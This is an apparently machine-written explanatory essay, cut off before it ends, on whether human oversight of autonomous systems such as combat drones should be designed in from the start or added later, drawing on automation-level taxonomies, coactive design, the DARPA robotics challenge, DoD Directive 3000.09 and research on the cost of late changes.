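# Building human oversight into autonomous systems from the start or adding it later

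## What oversight consists of and what it means to add it later

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person commanding each one. Missile batteries, airliner autopilots, military drones and AI agents are all examples to some degree. Human oversight is a person's ability to see what the system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. This requires information, the authority to step in, and a system that accepts the change. Engineers can work out all three together while designing the system or leave them until it exists. They may also discover after some years of service that their first attempt was poor. Specialists disagree about how much the delay matters.

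The US Air Force is buying jet drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, that pilots in crewed fighters will direct. The first of those fighters is the F-22, which entered service in 2005, long before the drone programme began. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command a drone over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a year later an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an FQ-44, one of the two models now on order. The Air Force's first budget request for fitting such controls to existing jets was just over $15 million, according to the defence news site TWZ. A newer fighter, the F-47, is also meant to direct the drones, and *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick,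 2026) describes it as still to come. Its designers could build displays for the job and plan the rest of the cockpit around them. Pilots of the two fighters would have the same formal authority over the same drone, but one would use purpose-built displays and the other a tablet in an older cockpit. Would they oversee the drone equally well, and if not, would the date of the design be the reason?

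### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a machine acts while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Telling a drone to search an area and redirecting it if needed is supervisory control, whereas flying it with a stick is manual control. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea while thinking about spacecraft. A signal to a distant craft takes minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it moment by moment, and Sheridan proposed moving part of the control intelligence on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for US Army air defenders, describes the structure that followed. The operator works with one computer, which takes commands and helps with decisions. That computer instructs a second one, which runs the process. In normal operation the operator never uses the second computer directly, and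 so knows about the process only what the first one passes on.

Sheridan gave the operator five functions: planning, teaching the machine (giving it instructions), monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. These functions form loops. Monitoring mostly leads to more monitoring, an intervention usually leads back to teaching because the machine needs a new instruction, and what the operator learns informs the next plan. Oversight can fail at any of these functions. For example, a pilot who has an excellent map of a drone's position but no quick way to give it a new task can foresee a problem but do little to prevent it.

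The interface consists of the displays and controls that carry information between person and machine. Authority is separate from the interface and concerns whether the person or the machine has the final say over a given action, and under what conditions that changes. Sheridan distinguished sharing control, where person and computer handle different parts of the job at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the job to the other. Trading raises the difficult question of when to take the job back. Hawley and colleagues want operators to know at every moment which party is responsible for each action.

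Interface and authority both depend on the control concept, the early decision about what the machine does alone, what the person decides, and where the person can intervene. This decision often gets little deliberation. Managers may assign functions to the machine before anyone has done an analysis, and the designer then has to work with the result. Or the engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remainder, which may not add up to a coherent job. Operators with incoherent jobs have trouble forming a mental model of the process, and without one they have little chance of intervening well. This is why Hawley and colleagues think a defective concept does more harm in an automated system than in a simple one. Operators of simple equipment can work around its faults because they handle the process directly.

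Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, for review after the event or for policy and governance. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use, such as a pilot redirecting a drone in flight. The definition above includes that kind of control but excludes any review that comes too late to affect the action. Under either usage, their warning about people "in the loop" applies. They warn that an organisation can assign someone to approve actions merely as a formality, when nobody built the system to act on that person's judgment.

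### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known way of describing the division of work comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Fully autonomous underwater robots were out of reach at the time, so they looked at the arrangements in between and arrived at ten levels. Suppose a drone's planned route runs into a thunderstorm. In the condensed form that most later authors use, the levels come out like this:

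| Level | What happens when the route meets the storm |
|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot works out a new route without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the possible routes and the pilot picks one |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests a single route |
| 5 | The computer flies the suggested route if the pilot approves |
| 6 | The computer flies it unless the pilot vetoes it within a set time |
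| 7 | The computer flies round the storm, then always reports |
| 8 | The computer flies round the storm and reports if the pilot asks |
| 9 | The computer flies round the storm and determines for itself whether to report |
| 10 | The computer handles everything and ignores the pilot |

A human's silence counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. If the pilot is too busy to respond, the drone stays on its old course at level 5 but turns at level 6. The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale for oversight, and an engineer may be able to make it by changing a few lines of code.

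The condensed list omits much of the original, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues re-examined in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The original was a three-page table with one column for the person's functions, another for the computer's, and arrows showing how each depended on the other. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as the choice of one route, but later authors applied the levels to whole missions and whole teams. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a true order. At level 3 the pilot still chooses, but if the computer has discarded the best route and the pilot has no other source of information, it is hard to say who holds the power. They also found that at one level the computer informs the person in time for the person to stop it, but the original's matching list of functions doesn't include stopping it.

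*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with part of this by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. In the storm example, the drone's radar detects the cloud, software estimates whether it will still be there when the drone arrives, a person or the software chooses a detour, and the autopilot flies it. A designer might automate every stage almost completely except the choice of detour, which would stay at level 5.

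The stages show a difference that a single number does not. Two drones might both wait for a pilot's approval before they turn, but one sends the pilot the radar picture, the forecast and the alternatives, while the other sends only a recommended route and a button. The pilot has the same authority in both cases but almost nothing to judge by in the second. Johnson and colleagues would add the computer's reasons and degree of confidence to the information the pilot needs, and they complain that even the four-stage model does not adequately describe what each party depends on the other for. Later writers have this dependence in mind when they ask whether a machine is observable, predictable and directable.

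Levels and stages are useful as a vocabulary but have done less well as a theory of how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that there is a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions of such models and what people observe in real complex systems.

### Five things to change afterwards

A retrofit is a change to oversight made after the system has been built or fielded. It can alter displays and their controls, authority rules, the machine's logic, procedures, or training. These changes differ greatly in how much access to the machine's internals they require.

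A new display requires no changes to the machine itself, as long as the machine already transmits the facts worth showing. Position and fuel are easy to show, but what the drone will do next is harder, because its software has to compute the answer and transmit it. If the original programmers made no provision for that, a new display cannot supply it. Hawley and colleagues describe a worse problem, which they take from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An automatic controller can mask a growing fault by correcting for it, so the displayed reading stays steady until the controller can correct no further. Making that reading larger or clearer would not help, because the operator needs to see how much the controller is correcting, and the machine has to transmit that information.

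Authority rules seem the easiest to change, since a commander can issue a memo saying that from Monday no drone may leave its route without the pilot's approval. The memo may be enough if the drone has a mode that waits for approval. Otherwise, the drone will still leave its route without approval until someone rewrites the software or adds an external gate that blocks unapproved commands. Manheim and Homewood accept such an external constraint as real control, provided that one evaluates the machine and gate together as a single system. The gate can block a bad route, but it cannot make the machine find a better one.

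Changing the machine's logic always requires access to its internals. Hardware once fixed the division of work between person and machine, and altering it was slow and expensive. Software can allow that division to change even while the system is running, but whoever makes the change still needs the code, the right to modify it, and a way to test what else the change has disrupted.

Procedures and training can add oversight without changing the machine. For example, an air wing can require pilots to check every proposed detour against a separate weather map. Some adjustment of this sort seems unavoidable. Hawley and colleagues tell first-time users of any automated system to expect a debugging period, in which they find out what it can do and often settle on a way of using it that its developers had not planned. Operators should learn how reliable the automation is, what mechanisms cause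 its likely failures, and which situations trigger them. An instructor can teach this only if someone who understands the system's internals has explained them, so a manufacturer's secrecy can weaken training even when nobody wants to change the code. Operators also cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has discovered yet.

### Timing, participation and depth

People who argue about early and late oversight tend to conflate three variables: when the designers settled the oversight, whether operators took part, and how deeply the change affected the machine. These can vary independently. For example, engineers can fix a control concept in the first month of a programme without consulting operators, while operators can get the machine's logic rewritten ten years into service. Co-design, in which operators help develop the machine's behaviour, the interface and the division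 of authority together, usually comes early and goes deep. The success of a co-designed system therefore does not show which of the three variables was responsible.

Whether oversight was added later can also depend on which aircraft one considers. The drone controls are plainly a retrofit to the F-22 cockpit, but the plan for the drones included direction by a pilot in another aircraft from the beginning. Lockheed Martin (2025) describes the interface from the October 2025 flight as suited to "both current and future platforms", so the same product may be an addition in one aircraft and original equipment in another.

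Two identical displays on identical machines serve a pilot equally well, no matter when they were designed. Timing can matter only by changing what is possible or affordable. Once the machine exists, the signal the operator needs may be missing, the cockpit may have no space, and the contract may prevent a software change. Before the machine exists, nobody has used it, so the designers are guessing at what operators will want to know. The dispute is therefore about which good arrangements become too expensive to add later, and which ones nobody would think of until the machine was in use.

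### Why early and late designs are hard to compare

Comparing the number of accidents in systems with built-in oversight and systems that received it later tends to make retrofits look bad, whatever their quality. Retrofits often follow accidents, so researchers tend to observe them on systems already known to be faulty, while older systems whose original oversight worked continue without one.

Comparing the same system before and after its retrofit is biased in the opposite direction. If a hundred identical systems each have a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident in any year, about ten will have one this year. If those ten then get a new display that has no effect, about one of them will have an accident next year. The record will show a fall from ten accidents to one, none of it due to the display.

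New designs are also hard to evaluate, because they usually come with better sensors, faster computers and new training, any of which could explain a better record. An early comparison may also understate how well a new system works, because it is still being debugged, while operators of the older one have had years to learn how it behaves. If F-47 pilots manage their drones better than F-22 pilots do, the purpose-built displays will be only one of several possible explanations.

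The available evidence comes from accident inquiries, field trials and simulator experiments. In an inquiry, investigators can use recordings, logs and witnesses to trace minute by minute how an operator came to misread a machine. This provides strong evidence that a particular flaw contributed to the accident. It does not show how often operators coped with the same flaw, and investigators can only guess whether earlier design work would have removed it.

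Field trials use the real machine and real operators, but they are few, and the organisers choose the conditions. In the October 2025 flight, the pilot commanded one drone through a specific mission profile. The flight showed that the link and the interface worked, but not whether a pilot can keep track of several drones in a fight. Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, was still raising this concern in December 2026.

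Simulator experiments are the best way to separate the variables. An experimenter can randomly assign operators to different displays or authority rules, give them all the same fault, and time their responses. But these experiments are artificial, and Jamieson and Skraaning want researchers to move towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face. Those problems include old contracts, full cockpits and inherited code, which make a late change more difficult than an early one and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

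## The case for designing oversight in from the start

Displays and controls depend on what the machine transmits and accepts, so people who favour early design conclude that oversight depends partly on the machine itself, and that engineers have to settle it while they are still deciding how the machine will work. The group that criticised the ten levels of automation has argued this most fully. *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) proposed that designers start with what the people and machines on a job will need from one another, and base the machine's architecture and its ability to act alone on the answer. Hawley draws a similar lesson from the Patriot missile system, that initial concepts are important.

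The group calls its approach coactive design. It only partly overlaps with co-design, because the published steps take account of what operators can do but don't require operators to help with the design.

### Why dividing up the tasks is not enough

Engineers usually list the tasks in a job and assign each one to a person or a machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, treat supervisory control as the best-known example of this approach. They object that whether a person or a machine is better suited to a task depends on the situation. To deal with this, some engineers let the system reassign tasks while it runs. But then someone has to work out what to reassign and when, and it is hard to predict how each change will affect the rest of the work.

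Coactive design starts from dependence. A robot is dependent when it lacks something it needs to do an activity competently, such as knowledge, a skill, time or battery charge. If it cannot open a door, the job stops until someone opens it, which Johnson and colleagues call a hard dependency. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do better by working together, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. The group's impression is that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

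Much of human oversight is useful even when the system can operate without it. A drone that can fly a whole mission alone does not strictly need a pilot, but the pilot may know that the target has moved. Engineers who consider only what the drone cannot do will find nothing for the pilot to contribute, and they may build the drone without a way for the pilot to send it that information.

Meeting one need can also create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but now the person needs a way to tell it where to go. Likewise, once engineers enable a drone to change its own route, the pilot needs to know when it has done so.

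### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues group the needs of people and machines working together into three categories. Each category includes requirements for the machine's software as well as the operator's screen.

Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of a party's status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. A drone's software must therefore keep the relevant facts in a form it can transmit. If a route planner combines danger, fuel and delay into one score and stores only that score, the pilot can see that the planner rejected a route but not whether the reason was missiles or fuel. A better display would not help, because the planner did not store the separate values.

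An agent is predictable if others can rely on its next actions when they plan their own. A planner that recalculates every second, and switches whenever one route becomes slightly better than another, will be unpredictable however its display is designed. To make it predictable, a programmer would have to change the planner itself, perhaps so that it keeps to its current route unless another is much better. Prior agreements and training can also make a machine more predictable, if it behaves consistently enough for people to learn what it tends to do.

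Directability is the ability to influence what another party does, whether through orders, suggestions or warnings. Software needs a point where this outside input can enter and affect what it does. Johnson and colleagues take an example from the roboticist Terrence Fong, whose robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When in doubt, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer, and if no answer came in time, it made the decision itself. Fong could arrange this because his design treated perception and decision as separate parts of the robot, each open to outside help; if the design had been closed to such help, the robot could not have used the person's answer.

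The three properties apply to the person as well as the machine. For example, a drone's software may need to register whether the pilot has seen a warning before it relies on the pilot's silence. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide only enough of each property to support the kinds of help the designers have chosen to allow, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

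### How interdependence analysis works

To find out how much is enough, the group uses a table it calls an interdependence analysis. The designer needs to know who will be on the team, what each member can do, and what situation they are likely to face. The designer first breaks the job into subtasks and lists what each requires, including knowledge, sensing, judgement and physical action.

Next, the designer sets out the possible arrangements of roles. In one arrangement the drone performs a subtask and the pilot supports it, and in another they swap. The designer then rates every party on every subtask with one of four colours, whose meaning depends on the role:

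| Colour | Rating of the performer | Rating of the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Has to help if it is to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The pattern of colours shows where the parties might depend on each other. An orange performer needs a supporter who can provide what it lacks. A yellow performer will sometimes fail, so the designer looks for someone who can catch or prevent the failures. Where both parties can do the work, the designer can let either do it and have the other as a backup.

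For each dependency worth supporting, the designer first writes down who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom. The designer then chooses the display, control or piece of software that will meet the requirement. Each choice can create or remove dependencies elsewhere, so the designer rechecks the table.

### A drone replans its route

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 kilometres a minute towards a target 150 kilometres away. Halfway along its path, an enemy missile radar switches on. The drone's software compares the signal with a stored library and estimates that the missiles reach 45 kilometres, so the drone has two minutes before it comes within range. With the drone performing each subtask and the pilot supporting it, a designer might fill in the table like this:

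| Subtask | Drone | Pilot | Reason for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the radar | Green | Red | The drone is nearer and has the only suitable receiver |
| Estimate the missiles' reach | Yellow | Yellow | The library may be out of date, and the pilot may have fresher intelligence |
| Generate possible routes | Green | Red | The software can compare thousands of routes in a second |
| Choose a route | Orange | Orange | Only the pilot knows how late the drone may arrive |
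| Fly the route | Green | Red | The pilot is busy flying another aircraft |

The fourth row implies that the pilot has to see how much delay each route would cause and that the planner has to accept a latest arrival time.

For the second row, suppose the pilot learned at that morning's briefing that this battery has older missiles, which reach only 30 kilometres. The shortest path around a 45-kilometre circle adds about 28 kilometres to the flight, or nearly two minutes, while the shortest path around a 30-kilometre circle adds about 12 kilometres, or less than a minute. If the drone must arrive within a minute of its scheduled time, the mission depends on whether the pilot can correct the estimate of the missiles' range.

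The pilot therefore has to see the estimated reach and where it came from (observability), know when the drone will turn (predictability), and be able to replace 45 with 30 (directability). The replacement also has to last. Each time the drone's receiver picks up the radar, the software looks up the missiles in the library and writes 45 into its record again. So the software needs to store the pilot's figure separately, label its source, and follow a rule about which figure to use. The rule should probably have an exception for when the drone detects a missile flying further than the pilot thought possible.

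Now suppose the engineers finish the autonomy first. They test the planner, find that it avoids every threat in its library, and hand it to the cockpit display team. The team receives one recommended route, so it builds a good map with buttons to approve or reject that route. The pilot can see that the circle is too large, but can only accept a late arrival or send the drone back to its original path, which runs straight over the missile battery. The team might then add a control for redrawing the circle, but find that a second later the circle returns to 45 kilometres.

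Nobody on the display team had reason to specify how the drone's threat record should handle two conflicting sources, and the planner passed its tests without a rule for this. A careful engineer could still have thought of the rule unaided, or could add it afterwards. By then, though, other functions may be reading the same record, and the engineer would have to check all of them. People disagree about how much work such late changes take.

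### Evidence from a robotics competition

The group's main evidence comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in 2013. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot in three tasks based on disaster relief. One was to walk across mud, hills and debris. Another was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The third was to get into a vehicle, drive it along a road with obstacles and get out. Teams had 30 minutes for each of five versions of every task, and DARPA kept the details of the versions secret beforehand. Every signal took at least half a second to pass through the network.

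Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, used coactive design and came first with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, MIT third with 34, and the ninth-placed team scored 23. DARPA had restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, but IHMC chose to communicate more with its robot and accept a penalty. The penalty was small. IHMC scored 95 on the organisers' measure of bandwidth saved, compared with 99 for Worcester and 77 for MIT.

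The analysis influenced what the team built. An operator couldn't help the robot keep its balance across a half-second delay, so the team worked hard on a reliable walking algorithm. Recognising a hose is easy for a person, so the team didn't write software for it. Instead, the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the robot's camera picture to mark where the real one was. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted over time, which made the virtual hose slide away from the real one. The operator could see this error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back, and did so 34 times during the five hose runs. The pilot in the drone example lacked a similar way to see and correct errors.

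A failure during development is at least as informative as the final score. The team tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to check it during playback. After many failures, the team made the playback go one step at a time and show the next movement in advance. The operator could then see a mistake coming but could only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also alter, repeat or skip a step.

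In the competition, the operator ran about ten of these recordings in each hose run and had to intervene in half of them. Eight of the 50 failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and 1% by setting individual joints, but Johnson and colleagues report that they would have failed three of the five runs without the joint controls.

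These details are good evidence that an operator's access has to extend into the machine's logic, since a clearer picture of the hose would not have helped when nobody could pause the recording. They are weaker evidence about when to build that access in. The analysis table showed that the robot could not verify its grip, but the team automated the sequence anyway and discovered the problem by watching it fail. Repairing the design was then relatively easy because the team had written the software and nobody was relying on it yet.

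IHMC's first place is weak evidence for coactive design, because the team may have had better programmers, a better walking algorithm or a more skilful operator. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without their approach. Every team also had the same nine months to prepare, so the competition compared different designs made at the same stage, and no team had to add oversight to a robot that was already in service. A proper test would give several teams the same robot and randomly assign half of them to use the analysis before writing any software, and the other half to add an operator's interface at the end.

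Later work shows that people outside the original group can use the method, but not that it gives better results. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, Zach (2016), then a Marine captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, applied it to a planned Marine Corps team of people, drones and ground robots. Zach worked through the steps of a reconnaissance mission and considered six mixes of Marines and machines, from Marines alone to Marines, drones and ground robots together. This produced a detailed list of design requirements while the system was still a concept.

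Such applications seem to be uncommon. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) complain that theories of joint work between people and machines often stay in the academic literature, inaccessible to the people who build the technology. This may be one reason comparative evidence is so scarce.

### A rule for autonomous weapons

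The US military requires human oversight to be designed into autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from the start. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had the same requirement. The requirement covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them.

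Some of the directive's provisions concern the interface, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Others require the weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. The weapon's software therefore has to keep track of these limits and detect when it is about to exceed them.

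The directive also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials to approve it again before anyone fields it. Both reviews apply when engineers add autonomy to an existing weapon, or change an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets so much that it falls outside the original approval. The Department of Defense also requires testing of later changes. The directive therefore adopts the principle of early design without assuming that an early review will be enough.

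Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the design requirement. They include operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous operation. The second exemption depends on how people intend to use the weapon, which can change faster than its software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons are capable of full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An engineer following coactive design would want to know whether such a weapon actually waits for the operator's decision or whether the operator has only been told to make one.

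The directive is also vague about how much oversight a designer must provide. "Appropriate levels" has no formal definition, and according to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level depends on the circumstances. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier version, stresses that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". A reviewer can ask whether the designers considered human judgment in time, but has no agreed standard for deciding whether they allowed enough of it. An interdependence analysis could supply some of the missing detail, since it identifies what an operator must see and be able to do, but the department does not prescribe one in its policy on weapon design.

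The rule may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version.

### Situations that the designers did not imagine

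An interdependence analysis takes the "anticipated situation" as one of its inputs. If the designers anticipate wrongly, they will omit subtasks or misjudge what people can do, and the finished table won't show the error. In the drone example, a designer who had never heard of outdated threat libraries would have rated the drone green for estimating the missiles' reach. The requirements would then have omitted the pilot's correction, as they did when the engineers finished the autonomy first. Early design might make matters worse, because the team would have built the wrong assumption into the architecture and not only into a screen.

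Johnson and colleagues have two replies. One is that designers should revise the table's ratings as they build the machine and see how it changes the work, as IHMC did with its recorded movements. This is sensible, but it makes their position less distinct from adding oversight later, because some mistakes will appear only when operators use the finished machine for real work, and correcting those is a retrofit.

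Their other reply is that designers can prepare for surprises without predicting them, by giving the team several ways to do the same thing. During one run, the IHMC robot's car went off the road on a sharp bend and had to back up to avoid a building. The automatic routine for selecting reverse failed because the bump had shifted the robot in its seat, but the operator saw what had gone wrong and engaged reverse by another method. Jalaeian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to displays. In complex and uncertain conditions, they favour continuously displayed information over alerts that appear only when a preset condition occurs, because a person may notice that a pattern looks wrong without knowing what the fault is.

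The second reply is stronger, and it gives early design the more modest aim of leaving operators with options instead of predicting everything they will need. But spare methods help only if the machine senses and transmits the relevant facts. The competition was also a fairly easy test of how teams handle surprises, since they knew the three tasks in advance and lacked only the details. Options also take time and attention to use. In the hose task, the IHMC operator changed the viewing angle an average of 34 times per run, but had only one robot to manage and half an hour to finish. A fighter pilot with two minutes to correct a drone's route while flying another aircraft could not make nearly as many changes.

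## The case for settling oversight after a system is in use

People who would settle oversight later think omissions like the pilot's missing correction to the threat library are normal. They argue that designers cannot know what operators need to see and control until real operators have used a real system, so any earlier design is mostly guesswork.

In the more serious proposals for settling oversight later, a programme would begin with simple, conservative controls, such as approval for every change of route, and keep most of its design budget for the changes that experience suggests. Hardly anyone proposes fielding a weapon with no oversight.

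### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, and Collingridge thought that people can seldom do both at once. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

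Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change with it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. As more functions come to read a drone's threat record, it becomes entrenched in the same way.

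More study at the start would help only partly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become clear only as people turn them into products, deploy them and use them on a large scale. What information a pilot needs likewise depends on tactics that nobody has worked out yet.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and remove it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling list long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure as the features that made him expect trouble. By those standards, a mistake about oversight would be hard to correct in a fighter aircraft but fairly easy to correct in a tablet strapped into its cockpit.

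Collingridge's advice therefore supports deciding late only where someone has already made late changes cheap. Croy objects that making them cheap also costs money. A developer has to decide how much to spend on making a system easy to correct, and that depends on how often mistakes will occur and how serious they will be. The developer would have to predict both, but Collingridge had said that reliable predictions were impossible at this stage. For example, nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution.

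Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the petrol car in 1908. This seems right, and drones are more like the electric car. Their designers cannot know which missile a drone will misjudge, but they have decades of experience with other automated systems, whose operators have often needed to correct a machine's model of the world. The designers can therefore predict the kind of change, though not its details.

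### The envisioned world problem

Collingridge's argument is about technology in general, while *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (Woods and Dekker, 2000) is about the operator's job. Designers usually study how people work now and build tools to help them. But new tools change the work, including what counts as expertise and how things go wrong, so a study of the current job may be a poor guide to the job operators will have once the tools are in use. Woods and Dekker called this the envisioned world problem.

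Before a system is in use, the operator's future job exists only in people's descriptions of it, and Woods and Dekker found four faults in such descriptions. People on the same project imagine the job differently. Every description is vague about much of what the operator will do. A description can conflict with what researchers already know about the effects of similar changes. And its advocates are too confident that the system will have the effects they predict and no others.

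A successful tool often unexpectedly increases the demands on its users. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this the law of stretched systems, under which organisations use any improvement to get more or faster work out of the same people. He quotes a history of the 1991 Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner, who found that much of the equipment meant to ease the burden on operators instead increased the demands on them.

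Suppose engineers design a display for a pilot with one drone, and tests show that the pilot can correct a route in 40 seconds. A drone that meets an unexpected radar has two minutes to turn, so the pilot has time to spare. The squadron notices this and gives each pilot three drones. If all three meet a new radar at once, the corrections take the full two minutes and leave the pilot no time to fly. The display works as well as it did in the tests, but the spare time it gave pilots led the squadron to add drones that can overload them.

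Operators also adapt to bad tools. For example, pilots might discover that entering a false arrival time makes the planner choose a better route. The missions then succeed, and nobody reports a fault. Woods warns that such workarounds hide a system's problems from its designers, who are likely to blame human error when a workaround eventually fails. This weakens the argument for waiting for experience, because years of use may teach the designers very little unless someone watches the operators.

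Some problems appear only in real use. A 1976 report on newly automated steel plants described supervisors who could not see what the automatic controls were doing, didn't know how their own actions would interact with the machine's corrections, and often let faults get worse. But researchers can find some problems of this kind before anyone builds the system. Dekker and Woods, who cite the steel report in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own courses, altitudes and speeds, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong.

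Dekker and Woods taught the proposed rules to working controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers, then had them resolve invented incidents together. These were incidents that could happen under any set of rules, such as thunderstorms, communication failures and a loss of cabin pressure. If controllers intervened early, they had trouble justifying the disruption to traffic and coping with the extra work, but if they intervened late, they had to take over a situation that might already be deteriorating. A computer that flagged exceptions did not solve the problem of when to intervene, because it usually flagged them too early or too late.

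Part of the difficulty was that a controller has to judge both whether two aircraft are getting too close and whether their pilots are already dealing with it. A computer can easily measure the distance, but judging how well the pilots are coping is much harder for it.

Dekker and Woods did not wait for a more complete system because they had learned from experience in many fields that designs become harder to influence over time. Their result is good evidence that people can find a serious flaw in an oversight scheme while it is still a set of proposals. It is less useful for working out the details, because the participants had learned the new rules for the study. It could not show how controllers would behave after a year in the job or which threshold would suit them by then.

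Changes made after a system is in use can have the same problem. *A very temporary operating instruction* describes a minor change to air traffic control procedures that managers made after an incident to deal with a known risk. The change unexpectedly impaired normal operations and created new safety problems elsewhere. The managers knew the existing work far better than the designers of a new system could have, but they still had to imagine how the work would go after the change.

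### Figures for the cost of late changes

The main objection to waiting is that if a change costs a hundred times as much after delivery, acting early on a rough guess may be better value than waiting for an accurate diagnosis.

The hundredfold figure comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who first reported the effect in 1976 and published the best-known version in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He drew on data from large software projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The increase was much smaller on small projects. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili put it closer to five to one for small, noncritical software systems.

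Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, looked for the evidence behind such claims and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They could not check the original figures because the individual data points are unpublished. For two of the four companies, it is unclear whether "cost" meant labour or money.

A NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), extended the comparison to machines. It assumed a project like developing a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite, and set the cost of fixing a mistake in the requirements at 1 unit if engineers find it while still working on the requirements. Fixing the same mistake costs 3 to 8 units in the design phase, 7 to 16 in manufacturing, 21 to 78 in integration and testing,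 and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

The last range is too wide to use as a multiplier, and one of the study's three methods worked from a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues accept that the study has real data from five NASA projects but criticise its review of earlier research. The review listed nine sets of figures from other sources. They say that only Boehm's came from actual project data and that four of the others were fictitious examples.

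Comparing errors by when they were fixed may also overstate the cost of delay. Reviewers probably catch the simple mistakes early, so those that survive into operation may be obscure ones that would have been expensive to fix at any time.

### A test on 171 software projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The programmers had logged their working time in detail and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it dealt with.

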